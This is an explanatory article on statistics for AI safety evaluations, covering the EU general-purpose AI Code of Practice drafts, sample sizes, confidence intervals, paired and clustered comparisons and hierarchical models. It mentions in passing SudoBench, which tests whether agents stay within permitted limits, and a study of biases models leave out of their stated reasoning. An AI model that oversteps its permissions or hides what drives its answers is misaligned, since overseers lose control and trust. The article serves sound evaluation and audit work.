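An earlier version of the Code, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), did include numbers in the key performance indicators (KPIs) it attached to many of its measures. It proposed that 75% of the evaluations in a Model Report should show high internal and external validity, that other people should have reproduced 50% of the evaluations for the highest level of risk, and that 100% of the evaluations should report their uncertainty.

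The draft described these indicators as preliminary, and some were weaker than they looked. The 75% target depended on someone deciding what counted as "high" validity, and the number did not make that judgement any more precise. The targets for reproduction and uncertainty were better because an auditor could have checked them by counting.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators (KPIs) and said that none should be expected in the final version. It described the reporting commitments as "sharpened" instead. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) described the change as a move from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations.

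The final text, published in July 2025, dropped the targets. It also dropped a separate commitment in the second draft to report "the level of uncertainty in their results", and the final chapter has no equivalent for individual evaluations. Developers must describe how they ran and scored each relevant test, and allow for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they don't have to report a margin of error for each score. The examples of how to demonstrate reproducibility also became narrower. The second draft included releasing evaluation data securely without naming a recipient, whereas the final version names the AI Office. Independent reproduction is still on the list, but a developer can choose another method that gives outsiders other than the AI Office no material for reproducing the results.

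### Can a developer fail the test?

There is a good case for flexible wording. A minimum of 1,000 items would be reasonable for a question set but unworkable for an uplift study, where every item is a volunteer who needs days of supervision. Fixed numbers also invite evasion, since a developer could reach 1,000 prompts by rewording the same 20. The drafters wanted measures that would resist circumvention and avoid unnecessary proxy metrics. In the final text, they also asked for the Code to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a developer who exploits a gap in the wording should not expect the AI Office to accept it.

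Critics replied that the drafters had postponed the difficult decisions. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* (2025) counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section of the third draft and asked who would decide what the word meant. The final glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so someone must still decide what is suitable.

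The critics' objection has merit in practice. Suppose a developer sends its model 60 harmful requests, gets 60 refusals and claims that the model complies less than 1% of the time. The developer has disclosed its settings, read every transcript and given the AI Office its code, so it can point to several of the glossary's examples. An auditor can still reject the claim, because 60 refusals are far too few to rule out a rate of 1%. But if the developer claims only that its model "reliably refuses harmful requests", the auditor has no figure to judge the sample against. Whether a sample is "large enough" depends on what it must show, and the Code does not require the developer to state that in numbers.

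The argument for flexibility therefore justifies leaving out a universal sample size, but not dropping the duty to report uncertainty. A developer can report a margin of error for a question set or an uplift study of any size, and the duty would not become outdated as methods improve. Where a margin of error makes little sense, as in some open-ended red-teaming, the second draft would have let the developer describe the uncertainty in words.

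The AI Office could restore much of this through guidance. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chairs who led the drafting asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and continuing advice from the AI Office on how to comply. No official guidance on sample sizes or margins of error appears to exist yet. The companies that signed the Code meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the safety discussion in July 2026 covered monitoring how people use models after release, and clauses that let a developer accept more risk because a competitor has released something unsafe.

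European Commission guidelines on statistical reporting would give developers a strong reason to comply, even without being law. The Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models explains that its existing guidelines for them are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

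Even without new guidance, the AI Office could ask the developer in the example why it stopped at 60 requests. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, and to be able to justify their choice of any best-practice or state-of-the-art method they rely on. The Code does not give customers or independent researchers the right to request this justification.

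## Deciding what to measure and how many tests to run

A developer can justify its sample size, whether 60 requests or 6,000, only by what it wanted to find out. Before testing, it therefore has to decide what quantity the score will estimate, how the tasks relate to the risk, and how small a difference the test needs to detect. If it decides after seeing the results, it can pick whichever answers make the model look best, and an outsider who sees only the final score will not be able to tell.

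### These questions, or all questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (on all questions like them) and applies the distinction to 22 models. Two models can have a detectable difference in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because random variation between runs affects estimates of both, while random variation in the choice of questions affects only estimates of generalized accuracy.

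Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of luck. If two models answer the same n questions K times each, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n.

Here ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question, and the two σ² terms measure how much each model's answers vary from run to run. For benchmark accuracy, the ω² term drops out.

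Suppose that the models average 52% and 49% on 198 questions after ten runs. In one of Miller's examples, difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial and the models' success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. Each σ² is then 1/6 and ω² is 1/12, so the standard errors of the difference are

benchmark accuracy: √((1/60 + 1/60)/198) ≈ 1.3 points,

generalized accuracy: √((1/12 + 1/60 + 1/60)/198) ≈ 2.4 points.

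The 95% margin is 2.5 points for accuracy on these 198 questions and 4.8 points for generalized accuracy. The 3-point gap is therefore statistically significant for these questions but not for the wider population. Only adding questions could change that, because even an unlimited number of runs would leave a margin of 4 points for generalized accuracy.

A safety claim nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because someone who wants to misuse a model will not stick to the developer's test questions. But if a developer claims, for example, that an update blocks 40 specific attacks that users reported, benchmark accuracy is the right estimand, because those 40 attacks are the whole population.

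Generalized accuracy also requires the questions to resemble a random sample from a population that the developer can describe. Benchmarks often don't meet this condition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for at least part of their content, while 12.3% consisted entirely of material that was easy to obtain. A developer can compute an interval from such material, but nobody can say what population it applies to.

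### From a risk scenario to a set of tasks

A score can have a small margin of error and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. NIST has observed that in many AI evaluations, the evaluators do not state precisely what they measured.

*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they start, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately. If a benchmark is only indirectly related to the risk, they should justify the connection with threat models (descriptions of who might cause harm and how) and specialist knowledge.

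To measure the risk that a model helps a small criminal group disable a hospital's computers, a security specialist might divide the attack into five stages: finding a way in, gaining administrator rights, spreading through the network, avoiding detection and locking the files. The tester then needs tasks for each stage, defences like a real hospital's, and a rule for what counts as success. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security would be much quicker to build, but a model could do well on it without being able to carry out any stage.

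Even with good tasks, an average over the stages can be misleading. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at four stages and 10% of the time at the fifth, its average is 74%. If the stages are independent, it would complete the whole attack about 7% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066). A criminal who can already do the fifth stage and uses the model for the other four would succeed about 66% of the time. Readers can't calculate either figure from the average, so the developer should report each stage separately and state what kind of attacker it assumes.

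Bean and colleagues' review suggests that few benchmarks reach this stage. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed, 78.2% came with a definition of the ability or behaviour in question, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also ends in 2024 and omits companies' in-house tests that were not peer reviewed, so it is only indirect evidence about developers' own tests for weapons or cyberattack risks.

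Some newer benchmarks start from a named risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which is meant to help government agencies determine how risky a model is in chemistry.

Flaws in the tasks can matter more in safety testing than elsewhere because they can make a model look safer than it is. According to Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a specific format, which some models find difficult. In a mathematics test, a formatting failure lowers the model's score, so the developer has good reason to find and fix it. The developer has less reason to do so in a test of dangerous chemistry, where the same failure makes the model look safer.

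Evaluators also need to check the difficulty of the tasks, since a test that every model passes or every model fails cannot distinguish between them. A small pilot with models is a more reliable way to do this than human judgement. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models.

### Calculating the sample size

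For two models that answer separate sets of questions, the usual formula for the number of questions per model is

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

The true scores are p₁ and p₂. The first z is 1.96 for a test at the 5% significance level, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power. For the earlier example of 70% against 75%, this gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.1875)/0.05² ≈ 1,250 questions per model.

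The tester can reduce this number by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one, which statisticians call pairing. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, carries no information about which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. The required number therefore depends on d, the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right:

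n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²]/(p₁ − p₂)².

Two models whose successes were unrelated would disagree on 40% of the questions in this example, and the formula would again give 1,250 questions. Similar models disagree less, so the tester needs fewer questions: about 620 at 20% disagreement and about 310 at 10%. The table shows how quickly the required number of questions grows as the difference shrinks, starting from a score of 70%.

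| Difference to detect | Questions per model, separate sets | Shared questions, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 620 |
| 3 points | 3,550 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 8,080 | 3,920 |

The saving also appears in real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

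Kotawala also warns that some users of standard sample-size calculators mistakenly take the answer for separate samples and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives half the correct number. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of 1,028. A tester who used 515 would have about a 51% chance of detecting the difference, not the intended 80%. Kotawala does not establish how often published evaluations contain this mistake, but an auditor can find it in a minute if the developer has recorded the inputs.

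Miller's paper, which many evaluators use as a guide, shows why the inputs matter. It recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example that requires 969 to detect a 3-point difference. The example sets ω² at 1/9, but the variances and correlation Miller lists give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730. Readers can correct the figure only because Miller published every step. The advice is still reasonable, since the example leaves out run-to-run variation.

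#### When tasks are expensive

Few agent evaluations or uplift studies come near these numbers. If a specialist needs 20 hours to build and check one realistic hacking task, 620 tasks would take 12,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. With 40 tasks and 20% disagreement, a developer can reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more.

This figure is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will detect with the chosen power. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, uses 45 scenarios per comparison. Its minimum detectable effect is about 18 points if the outcomes differ on 10 scenarios and 42 points if they differ on all 45. The benchmark can detect the large effects that its main claims concern, but a developer could not use it to show that a new model is only slightly worse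 than the old one.

Running each task several times makes smaller effects detectable, but only up to a point. By Miller's formula with the corrected ω², running each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7. Further runs add little because they don't reduce the variation between questions.

Uplift studies usually have to compare separate groups, because a volunteer who has planned a laboratory procedure once cannot plan it afresh with different tools. With 50 volunteers in each group and a 20% pass rate without the model, a study has 80% power only if the model raises the pass rate to about 45%. If the model raises it to 30%, the study will miss the increase nearly four times in five.

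"No significant uplift" is also the result the developer hopes for, so a small study works in its favour. It is better to set the largest acceptable uplift in advance and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it. If both groups in this study passed at exactly 20%, the interval would still extend to an uplift of about 16 points, so a developer that had set its limit at 10 points could not claim success. More official advice may be coming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft guide until 22 February 2027.

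Developers who cannot run a larger test can at least report the smallest difference their test can reliably detect. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports this minimum detectable effect for each benchmark, including 0.008 for one and 0.087 for another. The first benchmark can reliably detect a difference of 0.03, but the second cannot.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide for technical staff, is the closest thing to an official American template for planning. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers objectives and the choice of benchmarks, then running the tests, then analysis and reporting. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the international network's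 July guidance still cites the draft. Both documents concentrate on automated benchmarks, so a developer planning a human uplift study needs other guidance.

The plan should first name a primary outcome, the one result the conclusion will depend on. For an agent, even "success rate" is ambiguous. Suppose two models each succeed in half of all attempts at ten hacking tasks. The first always solves the same five tasks, while the second has an even chance at every task on every attempt. An attacker who can try each task five times will solve five tasks with the first model and nearly all ten with the second (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% of them). If the attacker in the risk scenario can retry, the primary outcome should be the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in a stated number of attempts.

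*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers themselves use five runs per task. They studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only marginally. They define reliability as consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rewording, the ability to predict failure, and limited harm when failures occur.

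The case for repeated runs is convincing, but safety testers have to interpret consistency with care. A model that builds a working cyberattack on one attempt in ten is too unreliable for a customer who wants an agent that works every time, but it is still a serious risk, since ten independent attempts would produce at least one working attack about 65% of the time.

#### Multiple comparisons

The developer also has to state in the plan how many comparisons it will make. If a tester compares two equally capable models on 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false significant difference is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the 70% against 75% example then needs about 2,400 questions per model instead of 1,250. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins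 for survey respondents, a similar correction for all 666 pairings of 37 models raised the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Lowering it to 0.28 again would take nearly three times as many observations.

For safety claims, the correction can protect developers at the public's expense, because it reduces false alarms by making real dangers harder to detect. No correction is needed if a developer must instead show that a model is below the danger threshold in each of 20 areas, with at most a 5% chance of error in each. If the model is actually above the threshold in one area, it has at most a 5% chance of passing there, so the chance of wrongly declaring all 20 areas safe is also at most 5%. The developer does need a correction if it runs several tests of the same risk and relies on whichever one the model passes. With five independent tests, a dangerous model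 has up to a 23% chance of passing at least one.

The plan should also name the statistical method. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. The search used a Bonferroni correction, typically for 30 to 190 concepts per model. Of the 52 biases it detected, 17 had 95% intervals that included zero, probably because the test accounted for the pairing in the data and the interval method did not. Both methods are respectable, so a developer who could choose between them after seeing the results could report either result.

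#### When to stop

A stopping rule determines when testing ends. If a tester checks for significance after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Some methods remain valid however often the tester checks, but they require stronger evidence. In Kotawala's reanalysis of a leaderboard, one such method roughly doubled the threshold for significance.

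Developers can be tempted to repeat a safety test until it finds no harmful responses. A model with a 1% harm rate has only about a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses to 299 requests. If the developer runs ten fresh sets of 299 requests and reports only the best, the chance of reporting a clean result rises to about 40%. The published record would look the same in both cases, so an auditor also needs the unreported runs.

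Testers can leave some details open at the start. They often have to revise prompts to draw out what a model can do, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts such revisions if evaluators record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It is sensible to revise the prompts on one set of tasks and take the reported score from a separate, unused set.

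Small samples need their own rules. *Qistas* (2026), a fairness test for language models, fixed its analysis in advance. Its software labels any group of fewer than 25 question pairs "insufficient sample" and reports an interval without a significance test. *Qistas* also raised the number of pairs in its refusal test from 30 to 50 after a power calculation showed that 30 would detect only flagrant bias. Even with 50, the test can detect a three-to-one imbalance in refusals only if the model treats the two halves of a pair differently in about 60% of pairs.

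A plan guards against choices made in hindsight only if the developer can prove when it wrote the plan. If the plan is too sensitive to publish, then before testing starts the developer can either give a copy to an outside evaluator or publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the text. An auditor who later receives the plan can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that the plan has not changed.

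## Computing the confidence interval

Fixing the statistical method in advance only helps if the method suits the data. The formula from the GPQA-Diamond example, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, suits a few hundred separate questions and a score well away from 0% and 100%. Safety tests often consist of a few dozen agent tasks, include ten rewordings of each scenario, or find no harmful answers at all. For such data, the formula usually gives an interval that is too narrow, so a developer who reports it claims more precision than the test supports.

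### One score from separate items

The usual formula is the normal approximation,

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed share of successes and n is the number of items. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With few items, or a rate near 0% or 100%, the bell curve fits badly. If a model succeeds at 2 of 20 hacking tasks, the formula gives 10% ± 13 points, an interval from −3% to 23%. A negative success rate is impossible, and cutting the interval off at zero would not repair the upper end, which is too low.

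The error comes from computing the standard error as if the true rate were exactly the observed 10%. Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, considers every possible true rate, computes the standard error for each, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed 10%. With z = 1.96, this gives

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n).

For 2 successes in 20, that is (0.196 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 3% to 30%.

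The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For x successes in n trials, its lower limit is the 2.5% point of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and its upper limit is the 97.5% point of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution, both of which a spreadsheet can compute. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, meaning that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, but it is wider than necessary on average. Here it runs from 1% to 32%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution. Here that is 3% to 30%, almost the same as Wilson's interval.

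Miller (2024) did much to bring error bars into AI evaluation. At the time, developers mostly printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was significant. Miller recommended printing the standard error in parentheses beneath every score, along with the number of questions, and using the normal approximation to compute the error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree that evaluations need error bars but argue against using the normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 items, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

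The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Safety testers mostly care about rates near zero, where the approximation does far worse. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and a tester sends 100, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers. The formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so its coverage for this model and sample size is about 63%.

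Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because that depends on the data. There is little need for such a threshold, since Wilson's interval takes no extra work and gives almost the same answer on large samples. For a score of 70% on 198 questions, Wilson's interval runs from 63.3% to 76.0%, compared with 63.6% to 76.4% from the normal approximation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson's interval for samples of 15 to 100, after simulations with artificial data and real benchmark results. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15 items.

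Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap, another popular method, with fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the observed results and measures how much the score varies between them. If all 20 answers are harmless, every new sample is harmless too, and the interval again has zero width.

Developers also misuse the normal approximation on answers that earn partial credit. The p(1 − p) formula applies only to results that are right or wrong. For other scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. If 100 answers have an average score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the correct margin is 3.9 points, while the right-or-wrong formula gives 9.6. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. The mistake makes the interval too wide, which can hide a real deterioration in a safety comparison.

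### When no failures occur

If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation on the right is known as the rule of three. No failures in 300 trials therefore bounds the rate at about 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI assurance, uses the exact formula, which bounds the rate below 10% after 29 trials with no failures. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. That may be affordable for single requests that software can send and grade. If an agent task costs $100 per run, the trials would cost $3 million.

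Doctors have faced the same problem with complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical authors who have advocated reporting an upper bound in such cases since 1995, because a record of no complications does not show that the risk is zero. AI developers could easily do the same, since they need only the number of prompts to compute the bound. The largest of the eight red-teaming suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so if none of them produced a harmful response, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.14%.

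The developer should say whether the bound is one-sided. The formula above puts the whole 5% chance of error above the bound, which makes sense when only a high rate would be a concern. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts only 2.5% above its upper limit, which is 1.2% for 300 clean trials. Both figures are correct, but an auditor who expects one and finds the other will think someone has made a mistake.

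One harmful answer in 300 raises the one-sided bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. To support a claim of less than 1%, a plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials, and a plan that allows two needs 628. As with any stopping rule, the developer has to choose the plan before testing.

The bound assumes independent trials that resemble the model's actual use, as *R-BED* acknowledges. Neither condition is easy to meet in red-teaming. If a tester writes 10 scenarios and rewords each one 30 times, the 300 clean results could be equivalent to as few as 10 independent trials, and the bound would then be 26%.

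### Items that share a source

Rewordings of a scenario, questions about the same passage and bugs in the same piece of software form clusters, groups of items whose results tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike. At 0, two items from the same cluster are no more similar than two items from different clusters, and at 1 every item in a cluster gives the same result. If each cluster has m items, the variance of the score grows by the design effect:

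design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A test with 40 scenarios, 10 variants of each, and a correlation of 0.3 between variants of the same scenario has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Its 400 items therefore provide as much information as about 400/3.7 ≈ 108 independent ones. If the model complies with 20% of the requests, the normal approximation for independent items gives a margin of 3.9 points. The correct margin is √3.7 ≈ 1.9 times as wide, or 7.5 points. If the model complies with none, the upper bound is roughly 2.7%, rather than the 0.75% obtained by treating the items as independent. With no compliant responses, the results contain no information about the correlation, so the developer would have to take the 0.3 from tests of earlier models.

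When the results do vary, the developer can compute a clustered standard error directly from the data:

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of (sum of the deviations in the cluster)²).

A deviation is an item's score minus the overall average. Suppose there are four clusters, each a scenario with ten variants, and the model complies with every variant of two scenarios and none of the variants of the other two. The average is 50%, the deviations in each cluster add up to +5 or −5, and the standard error is √(4 × 25)/40 = 25 points. Four independent items would give the same standard error, whereas the ordinary formula for 40 items gives 7.9 points.

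Miller applied this formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test carried about as much information as 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The size of the correction therefore can't be determined from the number of questions alone.

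In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect by drawing many samples of 100 mathematics problems and scoring a small language model on each. When all 100 problems came from different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation ρ was about 0.74 between variants of a mathematics template but only about 0.04 between software tasks from the same code repository, so a developer should not use a value of ρ from a different kind of test.

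Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters. Qiu resampled whole clusters, a bootstrap version of the same idea, and coverage fell to 85% with 10 templates, 53% with two code repositories and zero with one, since differences between repositories cannot be estimated from a single repository. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from a pilot study or earlier results and multiplying the ordinary margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which raised coverage on the same kinds of samples to between 93% and 98%. But coverage was as low as 76% for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. This is a serious gap for safety testing because attackers can usually retry.

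Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model of the clusters, the only method in their simulations with correct coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured that model because they generated the data from the model's own assumptions. Under other assumptions, they found a weaker result: Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal approximation.

The most common mistake is to ignore clusters altogether, but a developer can also define them too narrowly. The mathematics test in Qiu's study has three levels of difficulty, and templates at different levels derive from the same 100 original questions. Anyone who treats each template as a separate source misses that link. In red-teaming, a prompt from a chemistry teacher and one from a novelist probably belong to the same cluster if both ask for the same nerve agent, even if the prompts share no words.

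### Several runs of each item

Repeated runs of an item also form a cluster. For generalized accuracy, the score on all questions like those in the test, the developer should first average the K runs of each item and then apply the ordinary formula to the averages:

SE = (standard deviation of the n item averages)/√n.

Pooling all nK answers as if they were independent is a mistake. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, whose difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial. Pooling the 1,000 results gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, but calculating it from the 100 task averages gives 6.2 points.

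For benchmark accuracy, the score on exactly these tasks, only the variation between runs counts. If pᵢ is the share of successful runs on item i,

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1)).

In the same example, this gives a margin of about 2.5 points. The formula needs at least two runs per task, so a developer who ran each task only once cannot use it.

The pooled margin of 3.1 points is therefore wrong for both quantities. The error grows when a model solves most tasks either always or never. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Every repetition of the test gives exactly 50%, so benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, but with 100 tasks the margin for generalized accuracy is nearly 10 points. Real data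 can come fairly close to this. Ye cites a 2026 study of code evaluation by Zhou and colleagues, in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

Some testers avoid run-to-run variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against this because it changes the model under test. If a model's chances of answering different true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between one-third and 1, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, and the average rises to 75%. A safety score measured that way may not apply to the product people use.

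Repeated runs also provide little information about tasks that a model has never solved. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt will fail all ten runs about 74% of the time, yet an attacker who can try 100 times will succeed with 95% probability. Ye shows that when the number of attempts of interest is much larger than the number of runs, the data support only a lower bound on the share of tasks the model can solve. A developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability needs an upper bound, so it has to run more attempts or make a narrower claim.

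### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same items, the developer should subtract one score from the other on each item and treat the n differences as the data. For results that are simply success or failure, let b be the number of items on which only the new model succeeds and c the number on which only the old model does. Then

difference = (b − c)/n, and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

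Suppose a developer sends the same 200 harmful requests to both versions of a model. The old version complies with 60 and the new one with 74, including 50 with which both comply. So b = 24 and c = 10, the difference is 7 points and the standard error is 2.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13 points, which is evidence that the new version is worse. A developer who ignored the pairing would use

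SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

which gives 4.7 points and an interval from −2 to 16. It could then report "no significant change".

Comparing the two separate intervals by eye is no better. The old version's runs from 24% to 36% and the new version's from 30% to 44%, so they overlap even though the paired interval excludes zero. An outsider cannot recover the paired result from the two published scores. But if the developer also publishes the correlation between the item scores, which is 0.63 here, then

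SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × 0.63 × SE_A × SE_B)

gives the same 2.9 points. Miller recommends publishing this correlation with every comparison, and doing so would reveal nothing about individual prompts.

On small samples, the paired formula has the same weakness as the normal approximation. If two models get identical results on 20 tasks, b and c are both zero and the interval has no width. For paired samples of 15 to 100, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds 1 to b, 1 to c and 2 to n before applying the formula. For the 20 identical results, this gives an interval of zero plus or minus 13 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues had recommended a Bayesian method for small paired samples, but in Arawjo's simulations Bonett-Price had better coverage in the worst cases and ran much faster. It is also easier for an auditor to check by hand. If the developer also wants a p-value,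 Arawjo suggests McNemar's mid-p test, which uses the same b and c.

Human uplift studies compare separate groups, so their results can't be paired. If 15 of 50 volunteers pass with the model and 10 of 50 pass without it, the uplift is 10 points and the unpaired formula gives an interval from −7 to 27 points. For smaller groups or more extreme pass rates, Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's interval, which combines the two groups' Wilson intervals. Arawjo has not yet validated evalstats for separate groups.

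When one test combines pairing, clusters and repeated runs, the developer averages the runs for each item, subtracts one model's average from the other's, and applies the clustered formula to the differences. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired items and repeated runs and reads the output of common evaluation tools directly. Every method in the library is decades old, so a lack of suitable statistics is not a good reason to leave out the interval.

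### Hierarchical models

The methods so far estimate each score separately. A hierarchical model estimates many related scores together, for example those of several models in several subject areas, and lets each estimate borrow information from the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the simplest version, the estimate for one area is

w × (the area's own score) + (1 − w) × (the average of all areas), with w = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

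Here τ is the typical difference between areas and SE is the standard error of the area's own score. Suppose a model averages 30% across many areas of hacking, with τ at 10 points, but scores 60% in one area. With 200 tasks in that area, w is 0.89 and the estimate is 57%, but with only 10 tasks, w is 0.29 and the estimate is 39%.

Pooling usually makes estimates more accurate on average because extreme scores from small samples are often partly luck. For a safety claim, though, the area with the extreme score may be the one that matters. If a developer published only the pooled 39%, readers would not know that the model had solved 6 of the 10 tasks, so the developer should publish the raw counts too.

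#### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software from UK AISI for fitting such models with Bayesian methods. A basic version for several subject areas is

successes in area j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = θⱼ, θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

The first part relates the number of successes in an area to its true rate, the second converts that rate to log-odds so that estimates stay between 0% and 100%, and the third describes how the areas vary around a common average. The analyst adds priors for μ and σ. A computer then draws thousands of sets of values consistent with the data and the priors, and the 95% interval contains the most plausible 95% of them.

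The analyst also has to check whether the computation worked. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains of draws and check that they agree. The R-hat statistic should be close to 1, the software should report few or no "divergences" (failed steps), and the draws should carry as much information as several thousand independent draws. An auditor should ask for these diagnostics, because a failed computation can still produce a plausible interval.

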